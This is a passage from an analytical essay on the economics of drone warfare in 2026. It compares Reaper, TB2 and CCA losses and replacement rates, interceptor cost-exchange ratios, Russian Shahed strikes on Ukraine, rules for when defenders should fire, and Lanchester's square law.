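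Reaper losses against Iran were faster at first, with 11 lost by 9 March. They averaged nearly two a week through mid-August, compared with just over one a week in the 2025 campaign over Yemen. The Yemen losses show that the Houthis could steadily destroy $30 million drones without a sizeable air force. The weekly rates don't show which enemy was more dangerous per flight.

Ukraine had a similar experience with the Bayraktar TB2, a much cheaper Turkish armed drone that costs about $5 million. The TB2 did well in the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan and in the first weeks of the Russian invasion, but it became too vulnerable once Russia's air defences were working properly. Ukraine lost 26 TB2s, worth about $130 million, and had stopped flying them against Russian forces by the summer of 2022.

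At $5 million, the TB2 is near the bottom of the $2–20 million range that the US Air Force has used for attritable aircraft, and it costs a sixth as much as a $30 million CCA. The United States kept flying Reapers after losing ten times as much money on them as Ukraine had lost on TB2s, so whether an air force can accept losing a drone depends on its budget and supply of replacements as well as the drone's price.

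Ukrainian forces turned to far cheaper drones for reconnaissance. Miller reports that drones that had once flown a few hundred hours began to last only one or two sorties. If a drone lasts two sorties on average, each sortie costs $2.5 million in lost aircraft with a $5 million drone and about $2,000 with Ukraine's $3,900 Sokil. The Sokil replaces only part of what the TB2 did, since the TB2 also carried guided weapons. Oleksii Babenko, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Vyriy, said that without cheap, mass-produced drones "we will simply be left blind or run out of money".

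How quickly a force recovers from losses also depends on its crews. Ukraine can train operators for its cheaper drones in a week to a month, whereas NATO armies can take up to a year to train a drone pilot. A force that loses drones quickly but keeps its operators can return to full strength as soon as new aircraft arrive.

Miller still sees a use for expensive drones where the enemy can't shoot at them, but wants armies to own cheap ones too. Smaller countries may not be able to afford both. Britain has chosen to replace the Watchkeeper with 24 drones for £400 million, or nearly £17 million each. If Britain lost these at the rate it lost the Phoenix over Kosovo, about half would be gone in three months.

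The Pentagon reached a similar view of the Reaper. Its Defense Innovation Unit called for cheaper drones in July 2026, after Iran had destroyed Reapers worth more than $1 billion, according to Ars Technica's *US seeks cheaper hunter-killer drones after Iran destroys $1B worth of Reapers* (2026). Ars Technica compares the unit's plan for large numbers of cheap drones with Ukraine's campaign against Russian oil refineries and supply lines, which has overstretched Russia's defences with hundreds of inexpensive drones and missiles a day.

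The unit's objection to aircraft above $30 million is a problem for the CCA, which could cost nearly that much. A $30 million loss is no cheaper when the aircraft was designed to be attritable, as the Reaper's defenders could say the CCA was and the Reaper was not. Losing a CCA will be easier to accept than losing a Reaper only if the CCA accomplishes more before its loss, costs well under $30 million, or is much quicker to replace.

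### How fast factories can replace losses

The United States could afford to replace its lost Reapers, but almost none are for sale. General Atomics, the manufacturer, says fewer than ten "new" ones are available worldwide, including aircraft it could build from parts in stock and company-owned Reapers that have already flown. Buying all of them would replace less than a quarter of the 45 lost. Ynet's *25% of US Reaper drone fleet lost in war with Iran* (2026) reports wider concern at the Pentagon that the war was using up drones, cruise missiles and interceptors faster than industry could replace them.

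The four F-15Es are easier to replace, although each costs far more, because Boeing still builds the F-15EX. The Air Force has asked for 24 of them in fiscal 2027.

Many customers share the F-35's large production output. Lots 18 and 19 average 148 aircraft each, roughly a year's orders, while the US Air Force asked for only 38 in fiscal 2027. A new order takes two to three years to arrive, so the Air Force would receive only jets ordered before the war during its first years, unless other customers gave up theirs.

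Anduril says its factory can already build up to 150 CCAs a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*. If so, Anduril alone could build as many drones a year as Lockheed Martin sells F-35s to all its customers. The Air Force is ordering far fewer. Outside analysts estimated that its 2027 budget would buy 30 to 40 CCAs from both companies combined. Buying 150 a year at $30 million each would cost $4.5 billion, compared with the $1.1 billion the Air Force requested.

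Meeting the Air Force's goal for 2032, which Stassis reported, would take about 80 CCAs a year. General Atomics has brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to help it build the FQ-42 faster, according to *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted* (Trevithick, 2026). How long a CCA takes from order to delivery in regular production is still unknown. The Air Force wants to pay $150 million in advance for its 2028 purchase, which suggests that some parts have long waiting times.

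Even 150 aircraft a year is slow compared with combat losses. A factory working at that rate would have built 16 aircraft during the 39 days of heaviest fighting against Iran. In the first ten days, it would have built four, while Iran brought down 11 Reapers.

The rate of replacement can therefore limit a drone force well before cost does. Suppose an air force has 500 drones, each flying every other day. They would fly about 91,000 sorties a year, so a factory building 150 drones a year could make up for a loss rate of only 0.16 percent per sortie. At a loss rate of 5 percent, half the original fleet would be gone in four weeks, and the factory would have delivered 11 replacements.

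The same problem affects the break-even loss rate. In the earlier example, the $30 million drone cost as much per sortie as the $90 million fighter when the enemy destroyed the drone on 15.5 percent of its sorties and the fighter on 5 percent. For $15 billion, an air force could buy 500 of these drones or 167 of these fighters. If all of them flew every other day at those loss rates, with no replacements, half the drones would be gone in about eight days. After 19 days, there would be fewer drones left than fighters.

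Over their lifetimes, the two fleets would fly roughly the same number of combat sorties, about 3,200 for the drones and 3,300 for the fighters, but the drones would fly most of theirs in the first two weeks. That could be a great advantage if the early days decide the war, or if the first attacks destroy enough air defences to reduce the loss rate. In a long war of attrition, the air force would be left with hardly any drones and would have to wait for more to be built.

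It could instead buy a reserve in peacetime. An extra 250 drones at $30 million each would cost $7.5 billion, or $750 million a year over ten years if they became obsolete after that, before storage and upkeep. Cheaper drones would make the reserve more affordable, as would a factory that could increase output quickly, provided its suppliers could deliver engines and sensors at the same pace.

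## Drones against surface-to-air missiles

Shooting down a drone uses up weapons that factories can take years to replace. The fifth premise in the case for the drone is that those weapons cost more than the drones they destroy. Whether this is true depends on the price of the drone and the price of the cheapest weapon that can stop it.

### The cost of one engagement

Suppose a defender fires n interceptors, each costing I, at a drone that costs C, and together they have a probability P of destroying it. The defender spends nI whether they hit or miss. The owner of a reusable drone loses C only if they hit, which is PC on average. A one-way drone never comes back, so its owner spends C whatever happens. The ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's is therefore

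reusable drone: nI ÷ PC

one-way drone: nI ÷ C

The PAC-3 MSE, the newest missile for the American Patriot air defence system, costs about $4 million, according to the Modern War Institute. The table shows the results if a defender fires two at each target and the pair succeeds 80 percent of the time.

| Target | Defender spends | Attacker loses, on average | Defender's cost ÷ attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
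| $35,000 Shahed | $8 million | $35,000 | 229 |
| $30 million CCA | $8 million | $24 million | 0.33 |
| $90 million fighter | $8 million | $72 million | 0.11 |

The Shahed easily comes out ahead in this exchange, while the CCA loses, though by less than the fighter does. A reusable drone comes out ahead only if it costs less than nI ÷ P, or $10 million. The TB2 does, at $5 million, but a CCA would cost too much even at the $15 million that the Air Force hoped to pay for its second batch.

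An expensive drone can still have the cost advantage if it is hard to hit. The average loss from sending a $30 million CCA would be less than the cost of the missiles fired at it if two Patriots destroyed it less than 27 percent of the time, or if the defender needed more than six missiles for an 80 percent chance of destroying it.

The defender can use fewer missiles by firing one and waiting to see whether it hits before firing another. If two missiles together succeed 80 percent of the time, each has about a 55 percent chance on its own. Firing the second only after a miss gives the same 80 percent but uses an average of 1.45 missiles, which lowers the line from $10 million to about $7.2 million. There may not be time to do this against a fast or nearby target.

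In a war with China, CCAs would face Chinese missiles, whose prices China doesn't publish. If those missiles are cheaper than Patriots, a drone would have to cost even less than $10 million for the cost comparison to favor it.

### Cheaper interceptors

The Modern War Institute quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US forces in the Middle East, as saying that the United States has "flipped the cost curve" in drone warfare.

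The APKWS, an unguided rocket with a laser-guidance kit added, is one of the cheaper weapons now used to shoot down drones. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Counter-UAS* (2026) puts the kit at $15,000 to $20,000 and the whole round at about $35,000. Fighters had been shooting down drones with air-to-air missiles that cost $500,000 to $1 million each. Ukraine is also building interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. Goncharuk's *Cheap Missiles, Not Drones, Will Win the Next Air War* (2026) gives a reported cost of $90,000 for Iran's 358 missile.

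The next table repeats the calculation for each weapon, again with two shots and an 80 percent chance of success. The $3,000 figure for an interceptor drone is illustrative.

| Interceptor | Price of one | Price of two | A reusable drone wins only if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | $4 million | $8 million | $10 million |
| AIM-120 air-to-air missile | $1 million | $2 million | $2.5 million |
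| AIM-9 air-to-air missile | $500,000 | $1 million | $1.25 million |
| Iranian 358 | $90,000 | $180,000 | $225,000 |
| APKWS rocket | $35,000 | $70,000 | $87,500 |
| Interceptor drone | $3,000 | $6,000 | $7,500 |

These weapons don't all work against the same targets, so a drone's break-even price depends on the cheapest weapon that can stop it. Ukraine's propeller-driven interceptors fly at up to 280 miles per hour, according to Goncharuk, which is too slow to chase a jet. A drone that only a Patriot can stop can cost up to $10 million and still win the cost exchange, but one that an AIM-9 can stop has to cost less than $1.25 million.

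A slow, expensive drone can do very badly against the 358 missile. Goncharuk lists the Reaper among the aircraft the missile can hit. Even if 99 of every 100 missiles missed, the defender would spend only $9 million for each $30 million Reaper destroyed.

The price of an APKWS rocket doesn't include the cost of flying a fighter within range of the drone. At the $29,000 per flying hour that CNAS used for the F-35C, a two-hour patrol costs $58,000. That adds $14,500 to the cost of each kill if the pilot shoots down four drones. If the pilot finds only one, the flight costs more than the rocket. A Typhoon, a European fighter, can carry 14 of the rockets as well as its usual missiles, so it can engage many drones in one flight. Ukraine has reduced the cost of flying by hunting Shaheds with light aircraft, including a utility plane fitted with a minigun.

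A shortage of pilots trained to fly interceptor drones at high speed limits Ukraine's use of them, according to an analyst quoted by Inside Unmanned Systems. Software that takes over for the last seconds of the chase would help, but it wasn't yet widely used in spring 2026.

Some newer weapons cost little to fire. The maker of the LOCUST X3 laser claims it costs less than $5 a shot. In February 2026 Raytheon demonstrated a version of its Coyote interceptor that disabled several swarms of drones without destroying itself. Raytheon then recovered the interceptor for reuse.

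Most of the cost of weapons like these is in the equipment. The Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* estimates that a layered defence against small drones would cost $74 million for one military base, plus $5 million a year for support. The equipment lasts four to five years, so the total is about $20 million a year. That works out to $10,000 per drone if enemies send 2,000 drones a year at the base, or $1 million per drone if they send 20. The defender also has to equip every base that an enemy might attack, and CBO puts the purchase cost for 100 bases at $7.4 billion.

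### What Russia pays for each target it hits

The exchange with the defender's missiles tells an attacker little about whether its drones are worth buying. A more useful measure is what it spends for each target it hits:

cost per target = price of the drone ÷ share of drones that get through

The CSIS study of Russian strikes covers more than 14,700 one-way drones launched between September 2022 and December 2024. About 90 percent of the Shaheds failed to reach their targets, so Russia used ten $35,000 drones for each one that got through, or an estimated $350,000 per target. The Kh-22 cruise missile got through nearly 95 percent of the time but cost around $1 million per target.

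Published estimates of the Shahed's price ran from $20,000 to $80,000, which would put the cost per target between $200,000 and $800,000. Even the top of that range is below the figure for the Kh-22, whose price is also an estimate.

The Shahed is an expensive way to demolish a large, solid target because it carries only about 110 pounds of payload, compared with about 2,200 for a Kh-22. Per pound that gets through, the Shahed costs about $3,200 and the Kh-22 about $450. The Shahed is still a cheap way to damage many lightly built targets, such as electrical equipment.

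CSIS didn't calculate a cost-exchange ratio, because the data don't show which weapon stopped each drone. Ukraine brings down many Shaheds with heavy machine guns, or sends them off course by faking satellite navigation signals. The 229-to-1 cost ratio for a Patriot is therefore far above the average ratio for stopping a Shahed.

Cost per target is very sensitive to the interception rate. Ukraine's rate against long-range drones fell from 98 percent in February 2025 to as low as 80 percent that October, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine's "counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81% in December"*. At $35,000 per drone, that change would have cut Russia's cost from $1.75 million to $175,000 for each drone that got through. Stopping 98 percent of drones instead of 80 percent means shooting down less than a quarter more of them, but it makes each success ten times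 as expensive for the attacker.

The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026), a German political foundation, publishes a monthly count of the air war. It records the drones that get past Ukraine's defences and the targets they hit, so the estimate can be updated. The foundation counted 6,462 launches in March 2026 and about 7,500 in May. Welsch (2026) gives 5,744 for June in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*. The costs below are based on $35,000 per drone.

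| Month in 2026 | Drones launched | Got through | Targets hit | Cost per drone that got through | Cost per target hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 6,462 | 671 | 515 | $337,000 | $439,000 |
| May | about 7,500 | 634 | 458 | $414,000 | $573,000 |
| June | 5,744 | 571 | 485 | $352,000 | $415,000 |

CSIS's method counts every drone that gets through as a hit, and it gives a June figure nearly identical to the one for 2022 to 2024. Counting only the targets that drones actually hit raises the cost by 20 to 40 percent.

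Decoys, by contrast, lower the estimated cost per target hit. Only 63 percent of the drones in March were Shaheds or the similar Gerbera type, and the rest were decoys. If a decoy costs an illustrative $5,000, Russia spent about $300,000 for each target hit that month instead of $439,000.

### The switch to jet engines

In spring 2026, cheap interceptor drones seemed to be beating Russia's Shaheds. Ukraine's defence minister said in May that the share of Shaheds stopped by interceptor drones had doubled in four months (UNITED24 Media, 2026). Russian launches then fell, and Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) judged in *A war of drones* that Ukraine had gained the advantage.

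Russia responded by fitting its drones with jet engines. It launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July. Goncharuk gives their speed as about 460 miles per hour, compared with 90 for the propeller version, and they also fly much higher. An interceptor drone can't catch a jet from behind, so its operator has to meet it head-on, which succeeds less often. (Goncharuk runs a company that makes autonomous systems for drones and robots, and argues for investing in cheap missiles instead.)

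Ukraine's overall interception rate fell from 90.1 percent in June to 86.8 percent in July, according to Welsch. The drop was larger in the autumn, when jet-powered Shaheds made up more of the attacks. In October Ukraine stopped 89 percent of conventional Shaheds but 66 percent of the jets, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) counts 2,688 jets among the drones shot down. At a 66 percent interception rate, Russia must have launched about 4,100 jets, which is more than 60 percent of its Shaheds that month.

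Russia can pay more for a jet-powered drone than for a conventional one because a larger share get through. At $35,000 per conventional drone, with 11 percent getting through, Russia pays about $318,000 for each one that reaches its target. With 34 percent getting through, a jet-powered drone could cost about $108,000, three times as much as a conventional one, before Russia paid more per drone that reached its target. Goncharuk thinks an enemy might mass-produce such jet-powered drones for $20,000 to $50,000. At $50,000, Russia would pay about $147,000 for each one that got through.

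Ukraine's defences have since improved. In one week in late November, they shot down 77 percent of jet-powered drones and stopped 91 percent of the others, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). About 255 jet-powered drones got through, compared with about 70 of the others. For November as a whole, *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) reports 6,421 drones, about 44 percent of them jet-powered, and an interception rate of 82 percent. Most of these figures are based on the Ukrainian military's reports, and the counts differ in whether they include decoys. Small changes from month to month therefore mean little, but the gap between jet-powered and propeller drones is too large to be explained by these problems with the data.

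Russia has also begun using the S8000 Banderol, a cross between a drone and a cruise missile. Welsch puts its price at a tenth of a Patriot interceptor's, or about $400,000 if the Patriot costs $4 million. A defender that fired two Patriots at each Banderol would spend 20 times what the attacker did. But Ukraine stopped more than 80 percent of Banderols in early August, so at that price Russia spent at least $2 million for each one that got through. It spends far less for each Shahed that gets through, though a Banderol carries about twice as much explosive.

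### Interceptor stocks and output

A Patriot missile is worth more than its price when supplies are short. The United States and its partners fired at least 1,700 in the first five weeks of the war with Iran, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026). Replacing 1,700 missiles at $4 million each would cost $6.8 billion.

The main obstacle to replacing these missiles is time. Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* puts the factory's output of the newest type at about 650 a year, half of which go to foreign customers. The missiles fired in those five weeks equal more than two and a half years of that output. The US Army has asked for 3,203 more in fiscal 2027, but the first should arrive only in May 2029. Park expects American stocks to take three years or more to recover.

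By late July the United States had fewer than 1,000 Patriot interceptors left, according to Park in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*. ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026) reports that as few as 759 of these were the most capable type. If the defender fired two at each target and had nothing else to fire, an enemy could in theory use up all 759 with about 380 Shaheds, costing $13 million in total. In August an American official and a NATO official described the shortage of advanced interceptors in Europe as "beyond critical", according to PBS News' *U.S. Patriot missile stocks in Europe 'beyond critical' due to Iran war* (2026).

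Lockheed Martin plans to triple its capacity for the newest Patriot interceptor by 2030 (Singsit, 2026, *Lockheed Martin to triple PAC-3 MSE missile output*). A similar agreement would quadruple production of THAAD, a longer-range interceptor (Giangreco, 2026, *Lockheed Martin, General Dynamics get framework deals to surge Patriot, THAAD production*).

Even if Lockheed Martin reaches its target of 2,000 Patriots a year, they wouldn't be a practical defence against mass-produced drones. Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia makes about 3,000 jet-powered attack drones a month, according to Welsch. Firing two Patriots at each would take 72,000 missiles a year, 36 times that target and 110 times current output.

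CCAs are too few and too expensive to create the same problem for a defender. If Anduril built 150 a year and an enemy fired two missiles at each, the enemy would need 300 missiles a year, less than half of what the Patriot factory makes now. A fleet of 500 CCAs could use up 1,000 missiles if the defender fired two at each, which is more than the United States had left in July. But if the missiles shot down 80 percent of the drones, the attacker would lose 400 drones worth $12 billion, while the defender would spend $4 billion. This would fail as a way to exhaust the enemy's budget, but it might be worth the money if crewed bombers could then attack freely.

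A shortage of interceptors matters most when an enemy also has ballistic missiles, which a machine gun or an interceptor drone can't stop. On 1 August 2026 Ukraine shot down only one of 27 Russian ballistic missiles, and the attack killed nine people. President Zelenskyy said this was because the Patriots had no interceptors left, according to NPR's *The soaring demand for Patriot missiles, from the Middle East to Ukraine* (2026). From September to November Ukraine stopped 8 percent of ballistic missiles, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026), down from an average of 37 percent in the first quarter. The shortage probably isn't the only cause. Welsch reports that Russia has also made its missiles dive more steeply at the end of their flight, which makes them harder to hit.

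The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* concludes that the main purpose of Shaheds in large combined attacks is to exhaust Ukraine's air defences so that more of Russia's expensive missiles get through. A Shahed that Ukraine shoots down can therefore still be useful to Russia, which a calculation of cost per target does not account for.

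### What the interceptor protects

Many air defence specialists think a missile's cost should be compared with the loss the drone would have caused, not with the drone's price. Peter Mitchell, a US Army officer, points out in a Modern War Institute article that a $4 million Patriot is not expensive compared with a $2.5 billion destroyer and the lives of its crew.

Wes Rumbaugh of CSIS illustrates the risk of relying on a cheap defensive weapon. The destroyer USS *Gravely* shot down an anti-ship missile with its rapid-fire gun, using rounds that probably cost less than the missile. But the gun has a short range, and the missile came within a mile of the roughly $2 billion ship. Firing a $2 million interceptor earlier would have been worth the cost if it reduced the risk of losing the ship by a tenth of a percentage point.

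Captains can't always choose a cheaper weapon. Ships fight with the missiles they loaded in port, which navies choose with the most dangerous threats in mind. Short-range missiles are cheaper but protect only the ship that carries them, and in the Red Sea the US Navy was also protecting merchant ships spread over a wide area.

Shiffer (2024), in *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence*, compares the cost of air defence with the value of what it protects. On 9 January 2024 American and British forces fired about $17 million of munitions to stop 24 Houthi missiles and drones. A tanker that the Houthis hit later that month was worth about $60 million, and so was its cargo. The day's defence cost about a seventh of the value of that loaded tanker, so it paid for itself if each of the 24 weapons had more than a 0.6 percent chance of destroying such a ship.

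Shiffer also compares the $17 million with the cost of closing the Red Sea route, which he takes to be $10 billion a day. This comparison overstates what the interceptors achieved, because by his own account more than 55 percent of shipping had moved to the longer route around Africa despite the defence, so the missiles kept only part of the trade flowing.

Air defence also deters attacks. Mitchell argues that enemies don't fly crewed bombers over American bases because the defences make it too dangerous. They have to attack from farther away, with more expensive weapons and poorer information. A count of missiles fired and drones shot down doesn't include these effects. Costlow adds that nobody can count attacks that never happened, and that analysts tend to leave out whatever they can't count.

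Costlow also asks why critics apply the test so strictly to missile defence. An enemy could probably sink a $13 billion aircraft carrier with far cheaper weapons, yet the United States still buys carriers. Similarly, the $90 million fighter in the first table costs nine times what the defender spends on missiles, but air forces buy fighters for what they can do before they are lost.

This reasoning applies to the CCA as much as to the Patriot. If an interceptor's value depends on what it protects, then a drone's value should include the targets it destroys. A CCA that costs three times as much as the two missiles that shoot it down could still be worth the money if it hits an important target first.

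### When a defender should fire

The objection shows that stopping a cheap drone can be worth an expensive missile, but not that a defender can keep making that trade. Suppose an enemy sends one drone at a time against a $100 million power station, and any drone that gets through destroys it. Firing two Patriots costs $8 million and prevents an average loss of $80 million, so it looks worthwhile in any single raid. But the defender can save the station's value only once, however many raids there are. Over ten raids, the defender could spend $80 million on missiles, and the station would have only an 11 percent chance of surviving them all.

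Rumbaugh accepts this point, and says the United States can't intercept every Houthi missile indefinitely. He thinks air defence provides time to end the threat in some other way. Mitchell agrees that using a Patriot on a $500 drone isn't sustainable, and wants more cheap interceptors alongside the expensive ones. The power station's value justifies defending it, but not with a Patriot if something cheaper would work.

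A defender therefore has to consider what else the missile could do. It should fire if

P × D > n × (I + s)

Here D is the average damage the drone would do if nobody stopped it. The scarcity value, s, is the expected damage from being one missile short until a replacement arrives. It equals the chance that the defender will run out before then, multiplied by the damage that one more missile would have prevented.

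If missiles are plentiful, the scarcity value s is zero. Firing two $4 million Patriots for an 80 percent chance of stopping a drone is then worthwhile if the drone would do more than $10 million of damage. Suppose instead that the defender has an even chance of running out, and that one more missile would then prevent $20 million of damage. The scarcity value is $10 million, so each Patriot effectively costs $14 million, and firing two is worthwhile only if the drone would do more than $35 million of damage.

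Applying the rule to each missile separately gives a better answer than applying it to the pair. If each missile has a 55 percent chance of intercepting a $10 million threat, the first reduces the expected damage by $5.5 million, which is more than its $4 million price. The second reduces it by only another $2.5 million, which is less than its price, so the defender should fire only one.

Decoys raise the amount of damage a real drone must threaten to justify firing a missile. If 37 percent of incoming drones are decoys, as in March 2026, and the defender can't tell them from real ones, that threshold rises from about $10 million to $16 million when missiles are plentiful, and from about $35 million to $56 million when they are scarce.

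Cheap interceptors make it worthwhile to stop even drones that would do little damage. Five $3,000 interceptor drones, each with an independent 30 percent chance of success, would together stop an attacking drone 83 percent of the time. They cost $15,000 in total, so using all five is worthwhile if the attacking drone would otherwise do more than about $18,000 of damage. If the defender can replace them within days, using them barely weakens its defense against later attacks. It can then save its Patriots for ballistic missiles and for aircraft that the small drones can't catch.

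A missile's scarcity value also includes its deterrent effect. The missiles still in a base's launchers keep enemies away, so every Patriot fired at a drone slightly weakens the deterrent that Mitchell describes. Deterrence may be weaker against uncrewed aircraft, since the United States kept sending Reapers over Iran after losing dozens.

The rule gives a defender more reason to fire at a reusable drone than at a one-way drone. Suppose each would do $1 million of damage per flight. Stopping the one-way drone prevents $1 million of damage, which isn't enough to justify firing a Patriot. If the reusable drone would otherwise fly an average of 20 sorties, destroying it now prevents about $20 million of damage. It would then be worth firing two Patriots, unless they were scarce.

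## What a sortie achieves for its cost

A $30 million drone can cost less per sortie than a $90 million fighter and still be the worse buy, if it accomplishes much less on each flight. Planners therefore need to divide the cost of a sortie by its result:

cost per effect = (pC + o) ÷ E

The numerator is again the cost of a sortie, which is the loss rate times the aircraft's price, plus operating cost. E is the average effect of one sortie, such as targets destroyed, missiles launched, hours of radar coverage or enemy interceptors used up. The choice of effect can decide the result, because a decoy scores zero for targets destroyed but may score better than any fighter for interceptors used up.

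Setting the cost per effect of the two aircraft equal gives

drone's break-even loss rate = (drone's share of a fighter's work × fighter's cost per sortie − drone's o) ÷ drone's C

When the enemy destroys the $90 million fighter on 5 percent of its sorties, each sortie costs $4.7 million on average. A drone that does half the work of a fighter breaks even at $2.35 million per sortie. Subtracting its $50,000 operating cost leaves $2.3 million for losses, or 7.7 percent of its price. Its break-even loss rate is therefore 7.7 percent, compared with 15.5 percent for a drone that does all of a fighter's work.

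| Drone's share of a fighter's work | Break-even if the fighter's loss rate is 5% | Break-even if the fighter's loss rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15.5% | 0.8% |
| Half | 7.7% | 0.3% |
| A third | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| A quarter | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| A tenth | 1.4% | None; the drone always costs more |

To break even with the fighter, a drone that costs a third as much and does a third of the work has to survive about as well. In safe airspace, a drone that does less than about a sixth of the fighter's work can't break even, because its operating cost alone is too high for what it achieves.

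An aircraft shot down on the way to its target achieves nothing, so a high loss rate also reduces the average effect of a sortie. If all losses happened before either aircraft fired, the 7.7 percent threshold would fall to 7.5 percent, too small a change to matter at these loss rates.

### The cost of the weapons

Both aircraft can fire the AIM-120 air-to-air missile, which costs about $1 million. Suppose the fighter fires four per sortie and the drone fires two, and the enemy destroys each aircraft on 5 percent of its sorties. Without the missiles, the drone's cost per shot is $775,000 and the fighter's is $1,175,000, so the drone is 34 percent cheaper. Adding the price of the missile to both makes the drone 18 percent cheaper.

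The break-even loss rate stays at 7.7 percent in this case because the drone hits half as many targets with half as many missiles. If the drone instead fires four missiles but scores half as many hits as the fighter, perhaps because it launches them from a worse position, it uses twice as many missiles per target and its break-even loss rate falls to 1 percent. Whether a drone that is half as effective is worth buying can therefore depend on whether it carries fewer missiles or misses more often.

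### How the first CCAs compare with the F-35

Most of what the public knows about the CCA's performance comes from a graphic that General David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, posted in May 2025. The table combines figures from that graphic with published figures for the F-35A.

| | F-35A | First CCAs |
|---|---|---|
| Combat radius | 590 to 670 nautical miles | More than 700 nautical miles |
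| Top speed | Mach 1.6 | Classified |
| Stealth | Yes | Some; extent unclear |
| Maximum payload | 18,000 pounds | Not published |
| Where it carries weapons | Internally and externally | FQ-42: internally and externally; FQ-44: under the wings only |
| Sensors | Full set for finding its own targets | Not published |

Combat radius is how far an aircraft can fly, carry out its mission and still get back. Janes puts the F-35's at 670 miles, based on the Air Force's graphic, while Lockheed Martin says only that it is more than 590. By either figure, the drones should be able to go wherever an F-35 goes. Neither the drones nor the F-35 could fly from Guam to Taiwan and back without refuelling, since the distance is about 1,700 miles each way. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Reveals Range and Inventory Goals for F-47, CCAs* notes that even the new F-47 couldn't.

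The evidence on stealth is thin. Based on a graphic, Military Times' *Air Force eyes longer range for F-47 as combat edge in Pacific* (2025) describes the drones' stealth as comparable to the F-35's, but Defense One (2025) took the same graphic to mean they would have "some stealth attributes". The two designs also differ, and Rogoway argues in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026) that the FQ-42's internal weapons bay could be a large advantage, because missiles hanging under a wing make an aircraft easier for radar to detect.

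How much each difference matters depends on the mission. A drone that launches missiles at targets found by other aircraft needs enough range and stealth to reach its firing position, but only modest sensors. The FQ-44 has two attachment points for weapons, according to TWZ's *YFQ-44A Fury Fighter Drone Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (2026). If each holds one AIM-120, the drone carries as many as an F-35A does in the standard internal load listed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Lightning II*. By that count, a drone sortie achieves as much as a fighter sortie. But the F-35A's standard load also includes two large guided bombs, so the FQ-44 would achieve much less in an attack on a ground target.

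Even in air combat, a drone without a good radar needs another aircraft to find the target, and part of that aircraft's cost belongs in the drone's cost per effect. A radar good enough for the drone to find targets alone would raise its price. A decoy needs neither a good radar nor much stealth, since it is meant to attract attention.

Speed matters most for chasing an enemy or escaping from one, and it is expensive. A common design rule is that a subsonic aircraft that doesn't have to turn hard can match a supersonic fighter's weapons load and radius with half the empty weight and thrust. If the CCA is subsonic, much of its price advantage comes from giving up speed and agility, and a crewed aircraft could be made cheaper in the same way.

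### Lanchester's square law

Cost per effect counts each sortie separately, so by this measure three drones achieve exactly three times as much as one. Supporters of large drone forces argue that drones achieve more than that when they fight together. The mathematics behind this argument comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who published it during the First World War.

Suppose D drones fight F enemy fighters. Every aircraft can shoot at any opponent, and it switches to a new target as soon as it destroys one. Each side then loses aircraft at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it:

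rate of fighter losses = a × D

rate of drone losses = b × F

Here a is the rate at which one drone destroys fighters, and b is the rate at which one fighter destroys drones. Combining the equations shows that aD² − bF² stays constant throughout the battle, so the drones win if aD² is larger than bF² at the start. A side's strength therefore grows with the square of its numbers, but only in proportion to the rate at which each of its aircraft destroys the enemy's.

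At the example prices, $1.08 billion buys 12 fighters or 36 drones. Against 12 enemy fighters of equal quality, the 12 fighters would fight to a draw. The 36 drones have three times the numbers and therefore nine times the strength, so they could also draw if each were only a ninth as effective as a fighter. For example, each drone could destroy enemies at a third of the fighter's rate and be three times as easy to shoot down.

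If each drone is a quarter as effective as a fighter, the drones destroy the whole enemy force and about 27 of them survive. The nine lost are worth $270 million. A comparison of cost per effect would have favored the fighters instead, because a drone costs a third as much as a fighter but is only a quarter as effective.

The result depends on all the drones being able to fight at once. The next table shows the effect of changing one condition at a time, with each drone still a quarter as effective as a fighter.

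| Condition | Result for 36 drones against 12 fighters |
|---|---|
| All the drones engage at once | Drones win, 27 left |
| Only 12 can engage at once, and others replace losses immediately | Drones win, 12 left |
| The fighters destroy 12 drones before the rest can fire | Draw |
| The aircraft pair off in duels | Fighters win, 3 left |
| The drones arrive in three separate waves of 12 | Fighters win, 6 left |

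Poor coordination weakens the drones most. All 36 would win easily if they arrived together, but they are wiped out if they arrive in three groups, because the fighters outmatch each group in turn. Giving the fighters longer-ranged missiles or better radar can also cancel the drones' advantage in numbers, since each fighter needs only one early kill to turn a heavy defeat into a draw.

In duels, or when both sides fire into an area without aiming at particular aircraft, strength grows only in proportion to numbers. The square law's extra advantage for larger numbers no longer applies, so a drone at a third of the fighter's price has to be at least a third as good.

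Lanchester also assumed unlimited ammunition, but aircraft carry only a handful of missiles each. This limit often favours the larger force. Twelve fighters with four missiles each can fire 48 times, and if half the shots hit, 12 of the 36 drones survive, however good the fighters are in other ways.

### Why range can matter more than numbers

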